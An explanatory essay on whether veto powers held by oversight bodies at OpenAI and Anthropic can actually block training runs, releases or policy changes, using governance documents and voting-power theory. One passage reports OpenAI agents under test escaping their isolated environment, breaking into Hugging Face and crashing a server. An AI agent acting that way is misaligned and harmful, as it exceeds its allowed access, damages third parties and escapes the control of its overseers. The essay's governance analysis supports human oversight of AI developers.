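# Whether veto rights over AI developers' decisions work in practice

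## What a veto over an AI developer is, and what it means for one to work

A veto is the right to block a decision even when everyone else whose approval is required has given it. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have each given a body outside day-to-day management some formal power over major decisions. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect and remove a majority of its directors.

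The usual argument for such bodies starts from externalities, the harms that a deal between two parties causes to people who never agreed to it. A developer collects the revenue from a model, while much of the harm from an attack planned with the model's help would fall on people who never bought anything. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary corporate accountability does little for such people, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

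These bodies may or may not change anything. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, said OpenAI's safety commitments could be a very big deal or just "words on paper". A nominal veto is one that exists on paper, whatever its effect in practice. All of these bodies have at least a nominal veto.

### The decisions, and who takes them

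A veto over an AI developer could apply to four decisions: starting or continuing a training run, using a new model inside the company, releasing it to the public, and changing the company's safety policy.

A veto over public releases alone would not have covered some of the most important decisions of 2026, which came earlier in a model's life. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning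 run on hold, and it kept a significant number of internal workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard.

The safety policy may matter more, because it determines when anyone has to stop and ask for approval. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause if it could not keep those risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that commitment, which an escape clause had always made conditional, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in under five months. Someone who can veto releases that break the policy, but has no say over the policy itself, can lose that veto through a policy change, without anyone overruling an objection.

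Staff and managers prepare these decisions, and the chief executive usually makes them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive or a designate then decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and may decide without them, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. The advisers may have influence, but they have no veto. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but the framework does not require its approval before launch. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic require board sign-off before deploying models above some level of capability, which they considered a fairly small burden. Version 3.0 did not include this requirement.

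### Boards, shares and nonprofits

A board of directors is the small group that oversees a corporation. Usually, stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive's team hires everyone else. The board can assign a particular subject, such as audit or pay, to a committee of a few directors. Anthropic's board has a committee for safety and risk. In October 2026, the committee's two members were the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

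Shares normally carry one vote each, but a company can create a class of shares with special voting rights. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes an extreme case in which a single share carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters. Anthropic's seven co-founders decide by majority vote how to use that share. Shares can also carry special voting rights without any claim on profits, which is how the LTBT holds its power over board seats.

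Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against the stockholders' financial interest. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed its public purpose as well as the price. The legal form protects directors who say no, but it doesn't require them to. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that it gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce the purpose.

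A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors have a duty to pursue its stated mission. It can control a company that does have stockholders, usually by choosing that company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation has this relationship with OpenAI's business, which O'Brien described as "technically under the control" of the nonprofit.

### Four rights that people call vetoes

People use the word "veto" for at least four different rights. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the holder does nothing.

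With a right of approval, nothing goes ahead until the holder agrees, so a holder who doesn't respond blocks the decision. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the LTBT to approve the risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Approving the report is close to approving the decision, but not quite the same. It also matters how significant the thing being approved is. Since April 2026, the LTBT has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for these reports (Anthropic, 2026), which is a real right of approval but over a rather small matter.

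Under a power to halt or delay, a decision goes ahead unless the holder steps in, so a holder who hears of the plan late has less time to act. The SSC has this kind of power over launches. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gives the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

A right of consent to changes in the company's rules covers the corporate charter, the terms of a trust, or the safety policy, but not individual launches. If the holder does nothing, the old rule stands. Small differences in wording matter. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, material updates go to the SSC "for oversight". That falls well short of consent, because a committee that sees a change cannot necessarily refuse it.

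A holder may instead have the power to appoint or remove the people who decide. A decision goes through if the holder does nothing, and it may go through even if the holder acts, because the replacements have to arrive, share the holder's view and reopen the matter. The LTBT's main power is of this kind. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that this power reaches the chief executive only indirectly, because the trustees can replace directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive. Removing a chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023, does not by itself stop a launch either. Calling this power a veto is a stretch, but over several years it could matter more than a veto, because whoever picks the directors influences everything they do.

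A person or a body can hold any of these rights. The members of a body have to agree among themselves before it can object, and a member holds a veto only if they can block a decision alone.

### Getting one's way and making the difference

Suppose three people, A, B and C, vote by majority on whether to release a model. A *succeeds* if the outcome is the one A voted for. A is *decisive*, or pivotal, if A could have changed the outcome by voting the other way while B and C voted as they did.

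| B votes | C votes | Outcome if A votes "release" | Outcome if A votes "hold" | Is A decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| release | release | release | release | no |
| release | hold | release | hold | yes |
| hold | release | release | hold | yes |
| hold | hold | hold | hold | no |

If each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, A is decisive half the time, when B and C split. A's success rate is higher, at three quarters, because A always gets the result A voted for when B and C split, and gets it half the time when they agree.

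The political theorist Brian Barry had a name for the remaining quarter: luck. Barry took power to be the ability to change outcomes, in the direction one wants, from what they would otherwise have been, as *Power and luck* (2012) recounts. People can get what they want without any such ability, if others happen to want it too. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on how to assess voting rules, states Barry's idea as an equation that holds for every rule and every pattern of voting:

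success = decisiveness + luck

In the example, ¾ = ½ + ¼.

Now suppose, without assuming even odds, that A has been on the winning side every time over twenty releases. A's vote never mattered if B and C always agreed, but it settled every release if they always split. A's record of success is twenty out of twenty in both cases, so an outsider can't use it to tell which one occurred.

Scholars have sometimes, understandably, confused success with decisiveness. If all patterns of votes are equally likely, twice the chance of success always equals one plus the chance of being decisive (here 2 × ¾ = 1 + ½), so the two can look like the same quantity on different scales. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only under that condition. Directors who read the same briefing and owe their seats to the same people are unlikely to meet it.

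The philosopher Arash Abizadeh raises a serious objection to treating the ever-agreeing member as powerless. He argues that people who can count on finding others on their side have a kind of power, the power of numbers, even if they have no control over those others. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, reply that measuring someone's power means asking what would happen if that person voted differently and everything before the vote stayed the same. They imagine a man called Jones who prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain tends to follow his prayers, but it would have rained just the same if he had skipped one. A director who votes to hold a release because the test results are alarming, alongside colleagues alarmed by the same results, is in much the same position. Their reply seems right for judging a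 veto, since a veto is meant for cases where the others are not alarmed.

Even with a veto, a member can be successful without being decisive. If the rule changes so that a release needs all three votes, A's "hold" always prevails. But if B and C vote independently with even odds, at least one of them will also vote "hold" in three cases out of four, and the release would have failed without A's objection. A blocked release with A's objection in the minutes is therefore weak evidence that A's veto changed the outcome.

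### Two tests

The two questions to ask about any veto over an AI developer are whether its holder could change the outcome and how often the holder's judgement would in fact change it.

A committee can have the power to stop any of a developer's decisions and still almost never change one. Suppose a developer's staff propose twenty releases in a year, and the chief executive drops two and approves eighteen. A committee with a watertight power to halt releases looks at the same evidence and would object to three, including the two already dropped. It could stop any of the eighteen, but it changes only one outcome in twenty. If its members were replaced with people who think as the chief executive does, they would object only to the two dropped releases, and the committee would change no outcomes under the same rule.

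The same numbers can also understate the committee's influence. The chief executive may have dropped those two releases only because the committee was sure to object. If so, those decisions were anticipated vetoes, and the committee's judgement changed three outcomes, only one of which would be counted as a veto.

A veto that stops only one release in twenty, or in two hundred, could still be worth having if that release was the dangerous one. But the wording of the right alone doesn't show how often the veto will stop a release, so estimating that rate requires other evidence.

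The first step in assessing a particular veto is to write down who can block what, and who can undo the block. The second is to measure the formal voting power that these rules give each person. That figure then needs correcting for people who tend to vote the same way, and for informal influence, meaning power over how others vote, or over what they vote on, that the formal rules do not grant. The next step is to check whether the company asks the veto holder in time and obeys the answer. The record of used and unused vetoes comes last, because a long run without a veto can mean that the holder had nothing to object to, or that nobody asked them.

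## Writing down the rule: who can block, and who can undo the block

A decision rule gives an outcome for every combination of yes, no and silence from the people entitled to vote. Companies rarely publish one in that form. The pieces lie scattered across charters, contracts, board resolutions and press releases, and anyone assessing a veto has to assemble them by asking seven questions:

1. Which decisions does the right cover?
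2. Who votes?
3. How many votes does it take?
4. What happens if nobody acts?
5. Who can override the result?
6. Who can remove the holder or amend the right?
7. Who can enforce it in court?

All seven questions matter because the later answers can cancel the earlier ones. Even a clear committee vote to block a release achieves little if the chief executive can then dismiss the members.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a good example for writing down who can block a decision and who can undo the block, because two state attorneys general negotiated over its powers and made many of the terms public.

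### How the SSC got its powers

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024 as an advisory body to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members were four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined when he became a director, and OpenAI still listed Taylor and Altman as members then.

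In September 2024 the board turned the SSC into an oversight committee that could delay launches. Kolter took the chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Taylor and Altman left (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The board set out the new powers in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs instead of holding a meeting.

The state agreements came a year later, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan and obtained commitments in return for not objecting. California's commitments are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's are in a statement of no objection, which the Delaware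 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, the most recent change in the committee's membership. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement names Kolter as chair but doesn't list all the members. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the committee, it now has five members.

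### Which decisions the SSC can stop

The memorandum gives the committee two powers. Under paragraph 9, the nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. Delaware obtained the halting power in almost the same words.

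The part about thresholds is valuable because without it, managers could answer an objection by pointing out that the model had passed the company's own tests, or could loosen the thresholds until it passed.

The committee's power before release is less clear. Paragraph 9 refers to "model development and deployment", so the approval right ought to cover training and internal testing. But paragraph 11 names only releases, and it is unclear whether a pause in training counts as a measure the committee can require.

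Events in July 2026 show the kind of decision this gap could leave uncovered. OpenAI agents under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a reconstruction by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it, and the company resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Resuming the tests was the decision that mattered, but it was not a release, so the committee's most explicit power did not obviously apply.

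The SSC's power also depends heavily on what "safety and security" means. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The coalition wants to know, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could be classified as a safety matter or an ordinary commercial one. If the company's managers classify such decisions, they also determine whether the committee has any rights over them.

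The same phrase also determines when a second protection applies. Under paragraph 8, the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. A narrow reading of the phrase would limit both this duty and the approval right.

### How many votes it takes

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement states how many votes the SSC needs or how many members must be present. The answer may be in the written consent of September 2024 or in the contract between the nonprofit and the company. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release both, and noted that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it remained in place. Since then, neither document nor a definition of "safety and security" appears to have become public. The California Attorney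 General should have the contract, because paragraph 9 entitles that office to a prompt copy.

Without the contract, it is hard to know what the word "effective" adds to "approval right". It could mean that the committee's refusal binds the company, or only that the company habitually waits to launch until the committee is content. Paragraph 9 ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring, but that doesn't help much, because the committee shared its earlier power to delay releases with the full board and might have needed the board's agreement to use it.

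Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Publishing the contract would be an easy first step toward meeting that standard.

### What happens if nobody acts

Suppose a committee has four members and needs three votes to act. Under an approval rule, a release cannot go ahead until three members vote for it. Under a halt rule, the release goes ahead unless three members vote to stop it.

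| Members who want to hold the release | Approval rule | Halt rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| 1 | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| 2 | stopped | goes ahead |
| 3 | stopped | stopped |
| 4 | stopped | stopped |

Under the approval rule, two dissenters can block a decision because they leave only two votes in favour. Under the halt rule, the same two dissenters need a third vote to stop anything.

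More generally, if a committee has *n* members and needs *q* votes to act, it takes *n* − *q* + 1 dissenters to stop a release under an approval rule, and *q* dissenters under a halt rule. With five members and a simple majority, both numbers are three. So if Christiano's arrival took the SSC from four members to five, and if it decides by simple majority, the default no longer matters when everyone turns up. If it needs four votes out of five, the default matters a lot, because two dissenters can stop a release under an approval rule but a halt takes four. Under an approval rule, a single member has a veto only if the release needs everyone's vote.

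Absences widen the gap between the two rules. If one member of the committee of four is away, reaching three votes requires all the remaining members to agree. One dissenter can then stop a release under the approval rule, whereas stopping it under the halt rule takes all three. If two members are away, the committee can't reach three votes, so it can't approve a release under the first rule or stop one under the second. Basing the threshold on the number of members present would reduce this problem, but it would also tempt somebody to schedule the meeting for when the sceptics are away.

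The SSC's approval right and its halting power therefore have opposite defaults. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, which would fit either power. An assessor who has seen only the public documents should assess the committee's strength under each rule and treat the halt rule as the safer assumption, because paragraph 11 states that power explicitly, while paragraph 9 leaves the details to a contract.

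Under an approval rule, a committee of part-time directors could hold up a harmless update or an urgent security fix simply by being slow. A developer could reasonably require approval only for its most capable new models and use a halt rule for everything else. But it shouldn't make approval automatic after, say, five days without an answer, because that would turn the approval rule back into a halt rule with a deadline.

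### Who can undo a block

The memorandum neither provides a procedure for overruling the SSC nor prohibits overruling it, so one has to look at who controls the committee.

OpenAI's chief executive can't undo a block alone. Amending the company's contract with the nonprofit should require the nonprofit's agreement. Under paragraph 7, the company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its corporate governance guidelines or its mission. Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so it could respond to open defiance by replacing them.

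These protections and the committee itself all depend on the nonprofit's board. The board created the SSC's current powers by resolution, and a board can usually amend its own resolutions. The directors passed this one unanimously, but that doesn't mean they need unanimity to change it.

*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the first year under the memorandum, reports that the nonprofit's board has 11 directors. Suppose five of them make up the SSC and all five vote to halt a release. If a simple majority of the board can rewrite the committee's powers, the other six directors have just enough votes to do so. Nine of the 11 directors also sit on the board of the company whose release the committee has halted.

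The six wouldn't need to change the committee's powers if they could change its membership. Paragraph 10 requires the chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. It names Kolter as chair, but only as of the day the restructuring took effect. The memorandum doesn't fix the committee's size, give its members a term of office or protect them from dismissal. Suppose three of five members want to halt a release and two don't. If the board adds two supporters of the release, the committee has seven members and needs four votes to act. The three opponents can no longer order a halt, and the four supporters can approve the launch.

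If a veto's opponents can amend it or dismiss its holder, it is only as strong as the limits on their power to do so. People who want a release to go ahead can either win the vote in the committee or win the vote to change the committee, and they need only the easier of the two. If they already have the votes to change the committee, the veto only delays them and causes some embarrassment. A delay can still be useful. Directors who would let a launch through might balk at sacking a colleague to get it, especially if they have to tell a state official first.

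### What the attorneys general can stop

Under paragraph 11 of California's agreement, the nonprofit must notify the Attorney General in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the paragraph sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require the Attorney General's consent. Paragraph 19 requires at least 21 days' written notice of four other changes: a change of control of the company, a new mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The Attorney General can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review those changes. Replacing one SSC member with another probably isn't a change to the SSC's authority, though Delaware's broader right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover it.

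In paragraph 11, OpenAI also commits that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. Abolishing that power outright would therefore break the agreement, however much notice the nonprofit gave. The memorandum doesn't give the same protection to the committee's size, members or voting rule.

The company's safety policies are less protected from change. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised an integrated framework for model launches that the SSC would approve. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, gives the committee no such role. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to it, and the company has 30 days after an update to publish its reasons. The SSC could still halt a release that a looser policy allowed, but only case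 by case.

Few people could sue to enforce this floor. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and its terms apply only to the two parties, the Attorney General and the nonprofit. An SSC member whose decision the company ignored would have no obvious way to sue under it, and neither would an employee or a customer. The nonprofit could sue the company under their contract, but its board would presumably have to authorise the lawsuit. If most of the board sided with the company, nobody would sue on the committee's behalf, which in practice leaves enforcement to the two attorneys general. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

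California showed that it is willing to take OpenAI to court when it sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants. It cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which the state could have used without any memorandum.

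The case gives two reasons to be cautious about relying on a court to uphold a veto. First, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that's right, the state might struggle to find out what the SSC had decided, let alone whether the company obeyed. Second, the lawsuit came about four months after the attack. A company can launch a model in a day, so a court would have to issue an emergency order to keep a block in place.

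### Drafting that would close the gaps

Most of these weaknesses have a fairly simple remedy on paper.

| Gap | Wording that would close it |
|---|---|
| Unclear coverage | List the decisions by type, including large training runs and internal use, and let the committee decide doubtful cases |
| Unknown number of votes | Publish the number, count it from the full membership, and fix the committee's size |
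| Silence permits a release | Bar the release of any listed model without the committee's written approval |
| The full board can overrule | Make a block final for a set period, or require a large majority of the board and published reasons |
| The board can dismiss or outnumber dissenters | Give members fixed terms, allow removal only for misconduct, and freeze the membership while a block is in force |
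| The board can amend the right | Require an attorney general's consent, and exempt any decision already before the committee |
| Nobody independent can sue | Let the committee hire its own lawyers and sue in the nonprofit's name, with the release on hold until a court rules |

The remedies for amendment and dismissal should come first, because without them a board can repeal the others. They are also the riskiest to adopt, because they protect a bad committee as well as a good one. A member who has stopped reading the test results, or who objects to everything, would be as hard to remove as one whose objections are sound.

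One way around this is to give the power of dismissal to people with no stake in the launch, such as directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI couldn't do that today because its only two such directors, Kolter and Christiano, are both on the SSC, so each would be deciding whether to dismiss the other.

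## Measuring formal voting power

Formal voting power is the probability that one person's vote would settle the result. Anyone with the written rule can calculate it by listing all the ways the votes could fall and counting how often that person's vote would be decisive. It depends only on the rule, so two directors with identical rights get identical scores, even if one founded the company and the other joined last week.

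### Rules as simple voting games

Voting theorists call a rule a *simple voting game* when everyone votes yes or no and the proposal either passes or fails. The rule must also pass a proposal everyone supports, reject one everyone opposes, and never reject a proposal because it received extra yes votes.

A *winning coalition* is any set of people whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal even if everyone else votes no. Its members need not have agreed on anything beforehand. On a board where A, B and C decide by majority, the winning coalitions are AB, AC, BC and ABC. If A also has a veto, only AB, AC and ABC remain. A veto holder is anyone who belongs to every winning coalition, as A does here.

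At the other extreme is a voter with no power, called a *dummy*, who is not decisive under any pattern of votes. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the European Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Because the other five countries each had an even number of votes, their votes for a proposal could never total exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. A shareholder with 50.1% of the votes makes all the others dummies wherever a simple majority decides.

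### Four measures and the questions they answer

Three of the four standard measures start from the same count. Let *n* be the number of voters, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of yes and no votes. Let *w* be the number of winning coalitions. For a given voter, let *d* be the number of winning coalitions that would stop winning if that voter switched to no.

| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
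| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | How likely is this member to be decisive? | *d* / 2ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Coleman's preventive power | When a proposal passes, how likely is it that this member could have stopped it? | *d* / *w* |
| Coleman's initiative power | When a proposal fails, how likely is it that this member could have made it pass? | *d* / (2ⁿ − *w*) |
| Shapley-Shubik index | What share of a fixed prize can this member expect? | the sum of (*s* − 1)!(*n* − *s*)! / *n*! over the *d* coalitions, where *s* is the size of each |

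Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the first of these measures in 1946, when people were considering how to divide votes among nations in the new United Nations. He assumed that everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, so all 2ⁿ voting patterns among n voters are equally likely. Hardly anyone noticed his work, and Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace how the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in the 1960s, which is why the measure carries both names.

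The sociologist James Coleman also worked without knowing of Penrose. His *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) used the same coin-toss assumption and separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Coleman defined the power of a collectivity to act as the chance that a proposal passes, which is the fraction *w* / 2ⁿ.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik based their 1954 index on the theory of bargaining. In their model, the winning side gets a fixed prize and divides it under a binding agreement. The calculation covers every order in which the members could vote yes one at a time. In each order, the member whose vote first secures the proposal is pivotal. A member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

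Coleman objected that a collective decision usually has consequences of its own, which the winning voters can't divide among themselves. If a released model helps somebody attack a power grid, for example, the harm is the same whichever directors voted for the release, and a director who voted against it doesn't escape the harm. Felsenthal and Machover therefore distinguish power as influence over the outcome from power as a share of a prize, and judging a veto over an AI developer requires a measure of influence.

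The Shapley-Shubik index can also measure influence, but under a different assumption about how members vote. In a model by the mathematician Philip Straffin, described in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026), each proposal has an acceptability, *p*, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and every member votes yes with probability *p*. A member's chance of being decisive then equals their Shapley-Shubik index. Kirsch and Langner (2018), in *Power indices and minimal winning coalitions*, recommend this index where a common belief influences all the voters, and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure where they vote independently. Directors who read the same test results seem closer to the first case. But the index then depends on one assumed kind of agreement between voters as well as on the voting rule, and real boards may agree in other ways.

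### A seven-member board, with and without a veto

On a board of seven that decides on releases by majority, a release needs four votes. A member is decisive when the other six split three to three. This happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six can vote, so each member is decisive with probability 20/64, or 0.3125. The release passes in half of the 128 ways the full board can vote.

If one member, V, has a veto, a release still needs four votes, but V's must be among them. V is decisive whenever at least three of the other six members vote for the release, because V's vote then determines whether it passes. Exactly three vote for it in 20 of their possible voting patterns, four in 15, five in 6 and all six in 1, so V is decisive in 42 of the 64 patterns.

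Any other member is decisive only when V and exactly two of the remaining five members vote yes, which happens in 10 of the 64 voting patterns.

Coleman's measures use the number of winning coalitions, which is also 42, because a release passes only when V votes yes and the other votes form one of the 42 patterns just counted. The other 86 of the 128 possible voting patterns fail. V could have stopped every release that passes, so its preventive power is 42/42, or 1. V could also have turned 42 of the 86 failures into releases.

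For the Shapley-Shubik index, V is pivotal if at least three members are ahead in the queue, so V must arrive fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh. The chance of that is 4/7. The other six members share the remaining 3/7 equally, or 1/14 each.

| | Each member, plain majority | V, with a veto | Each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf | 20/64 = 0.31 | 42/64 = 0.66 | 10/64 = 0.16 |
| Preventive power | 20/64 = 0.31 | 42/42 = 1 | 10/42 = 0.24 |
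| Initiative power | 20/64 = 0.31 | 42/86 = 0.49 | 10/86 = 0.12 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1/7 = 0.14 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 1/14 = 0.07 |

The veto roughly doubles V's chance of being decisive and halves everyone else's. The others lose more initiative power than preventive power, because they can still help vote down a release but now need V's agreement to pass anything. The share of proposals that pass falls from a half to about a third.

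V has 4.2 times as much power as any other member on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure and eight times as much on the Shapley-Shubik index. The ratios differ because the Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to lopsided votes, and only V, as the veto holder, can be decisive against a large majority. Under the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, so the other six all vote yes only once in 64 times. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, members share a probability *p* of voting yes, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Every number of yes votes from none to six is then equally likely, so the other six all vote yes one time in seven.

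The choice of measure can matter even more in shareholder votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) gives a company-like example in which one voter has 20% of the votes, 100 small voters share the rest equally, and a majority decides. The large voter has about 25% of the total power on the Shapley-Shubik index and 74% on the Banzhaf index, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure rescaled so that all voters' scores add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover report that the economist Dennis Leech found the Banzhaf figures much closer to expert judgements of large shareholders' real power in big corporations.

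Rescaling can hide differences between voting rules. If all seven board members had a veto, each would have one seventh of the total power, as under plain majority rule, but each member's chance of being decisive would fall from 20/64 to 1/64. Comparing two rules therefore requires the unscaled figures.

### A committee that can only block

OpenAI's management and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decide separately. Managers decide whether they want a release, and the committee can stop it. If the committee has five members and blocks by majority, a member is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible voting patterns (0.375).

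The 0.375 figure applies only when management wants a release. If management wants one half the time, each member is decisive in 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875 of all cases. The one-half is an assumption, equivalent to a coin toss, used when we don't know what management wants. If management wants to release 18 times out of 20, the figure is 0.9 × 0.375, or about 0.34. A member of a blocking committee is therefore decisive more often when management wants to release more often, even under the same committee rules.

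The Penrose-Banzhaf measure doesn't distinguish between a committee that votes to approve releases and one that votes to halt them, although the difference matters a great deal. Suppose either decision needs four votes out of five. In both cases, a member is decisive when exactly three of the other four favour acting. This happens in 4 of the 16 ways those four can vote, so the member's score is 0.25.

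| Four votes out of five needed to act | Approval rule | Halt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that the committee lets through | 6/32 | 26/32 |
| Penrose-Banzhaf | 4/16 = 0.25 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Preventive power | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/26 = 0.15 |
| Initiative power | 4/26 = 0.15 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Under the approval rule, a single member could have stopped two thirds of the releases that get through, compared with about one in seven under the halt rule. The SSC's voting rule isn't public, so an outsider who reports a single figure for its members' power is probably guessing which rule applies. Coleman's pair of numbers at least lets readers see which rule was assumed.

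### What a veto cannot do

The veto also raises V's initiative power, to 42/86, because withdrawing a veto counts as initiating a release. In all 42 cases, at least three other members already wanted the release and V's objection was the only obstacle.

Suppose instead that V wants the board to do something, such as double the budget for safety testing. V votes yes, and the motion passes if at least three of the other six agree, which has a probability of 42/64. The veto doesn't improve V's chances, because V's motion would need the same three votes without it. But it reduces the probability that another member's motion passes from 42/64 to 26/64, because that motion now needs V's vote and at least two more from the remaining five.

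The holder of a veto over releases can keep a model off the market but can't order the company to do safety work, such as hiring evaluators, repairing a security flaw or moving researchers from one project to another. The holder can bargain for this work by refusing to allow the release until the company has done it. The SSC's power to require safety measures goes a little further, because the committee doesn't have to choose between a flawed launch and no launch.

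This kind of bargaining only works while the company wants something from the veto holder. A developer about to launch a flagship product has a strong reason to agree to another month of tests, but a release veto gives its holder no leverage over a developer that is content to keep a dangerous model for its own researchers. A safety body that is meant to start work as well as stop it should have a budget and staff, or the right to put motions to a vote.

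### More vetoes, less change

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is required to change a policy. In his account, each veto player accepts only changes they prefer to the status quo, so a proposal can succeed only if all of them prefer it. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of such proposals or leave it the same, but can't enlarge it.

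For example, suppose a developer's policy requires six weeks of testing before a release, and everyone prefers a testing period closer to their own ideal. The chief executive wants eight weeks, so accepts anything from six to ten. The safety committee wants ten weeks, so accepts anything from six to fourteen. They can agree on any period from six to ten weeks.

- If a third veto player would like nine weeks, they accept anything between six and twelve. The range of possible agreements doesn't change.
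- If the third veto player would like seven weeks, they accept only six to eight, and the range shrinks to that.
- If the third veto player would like five weeks, they accept only four to six. The policy is stuck at six weeks, although two of the three want more testing.

How much veto players disagree therefore matters as much as how many there are. An extra veto is redundant if its holder wants much the same as the people who already have one. Tsebelis adds that whoever makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals has an advantage, which shrinks as the range of outcomes acceptable to every veto player narrows. With two veto players, the chief executive would propose eight weeks and the committee nearly ten. If someone who wants seven weeks also gets a veto, either proposer would choose about eight.

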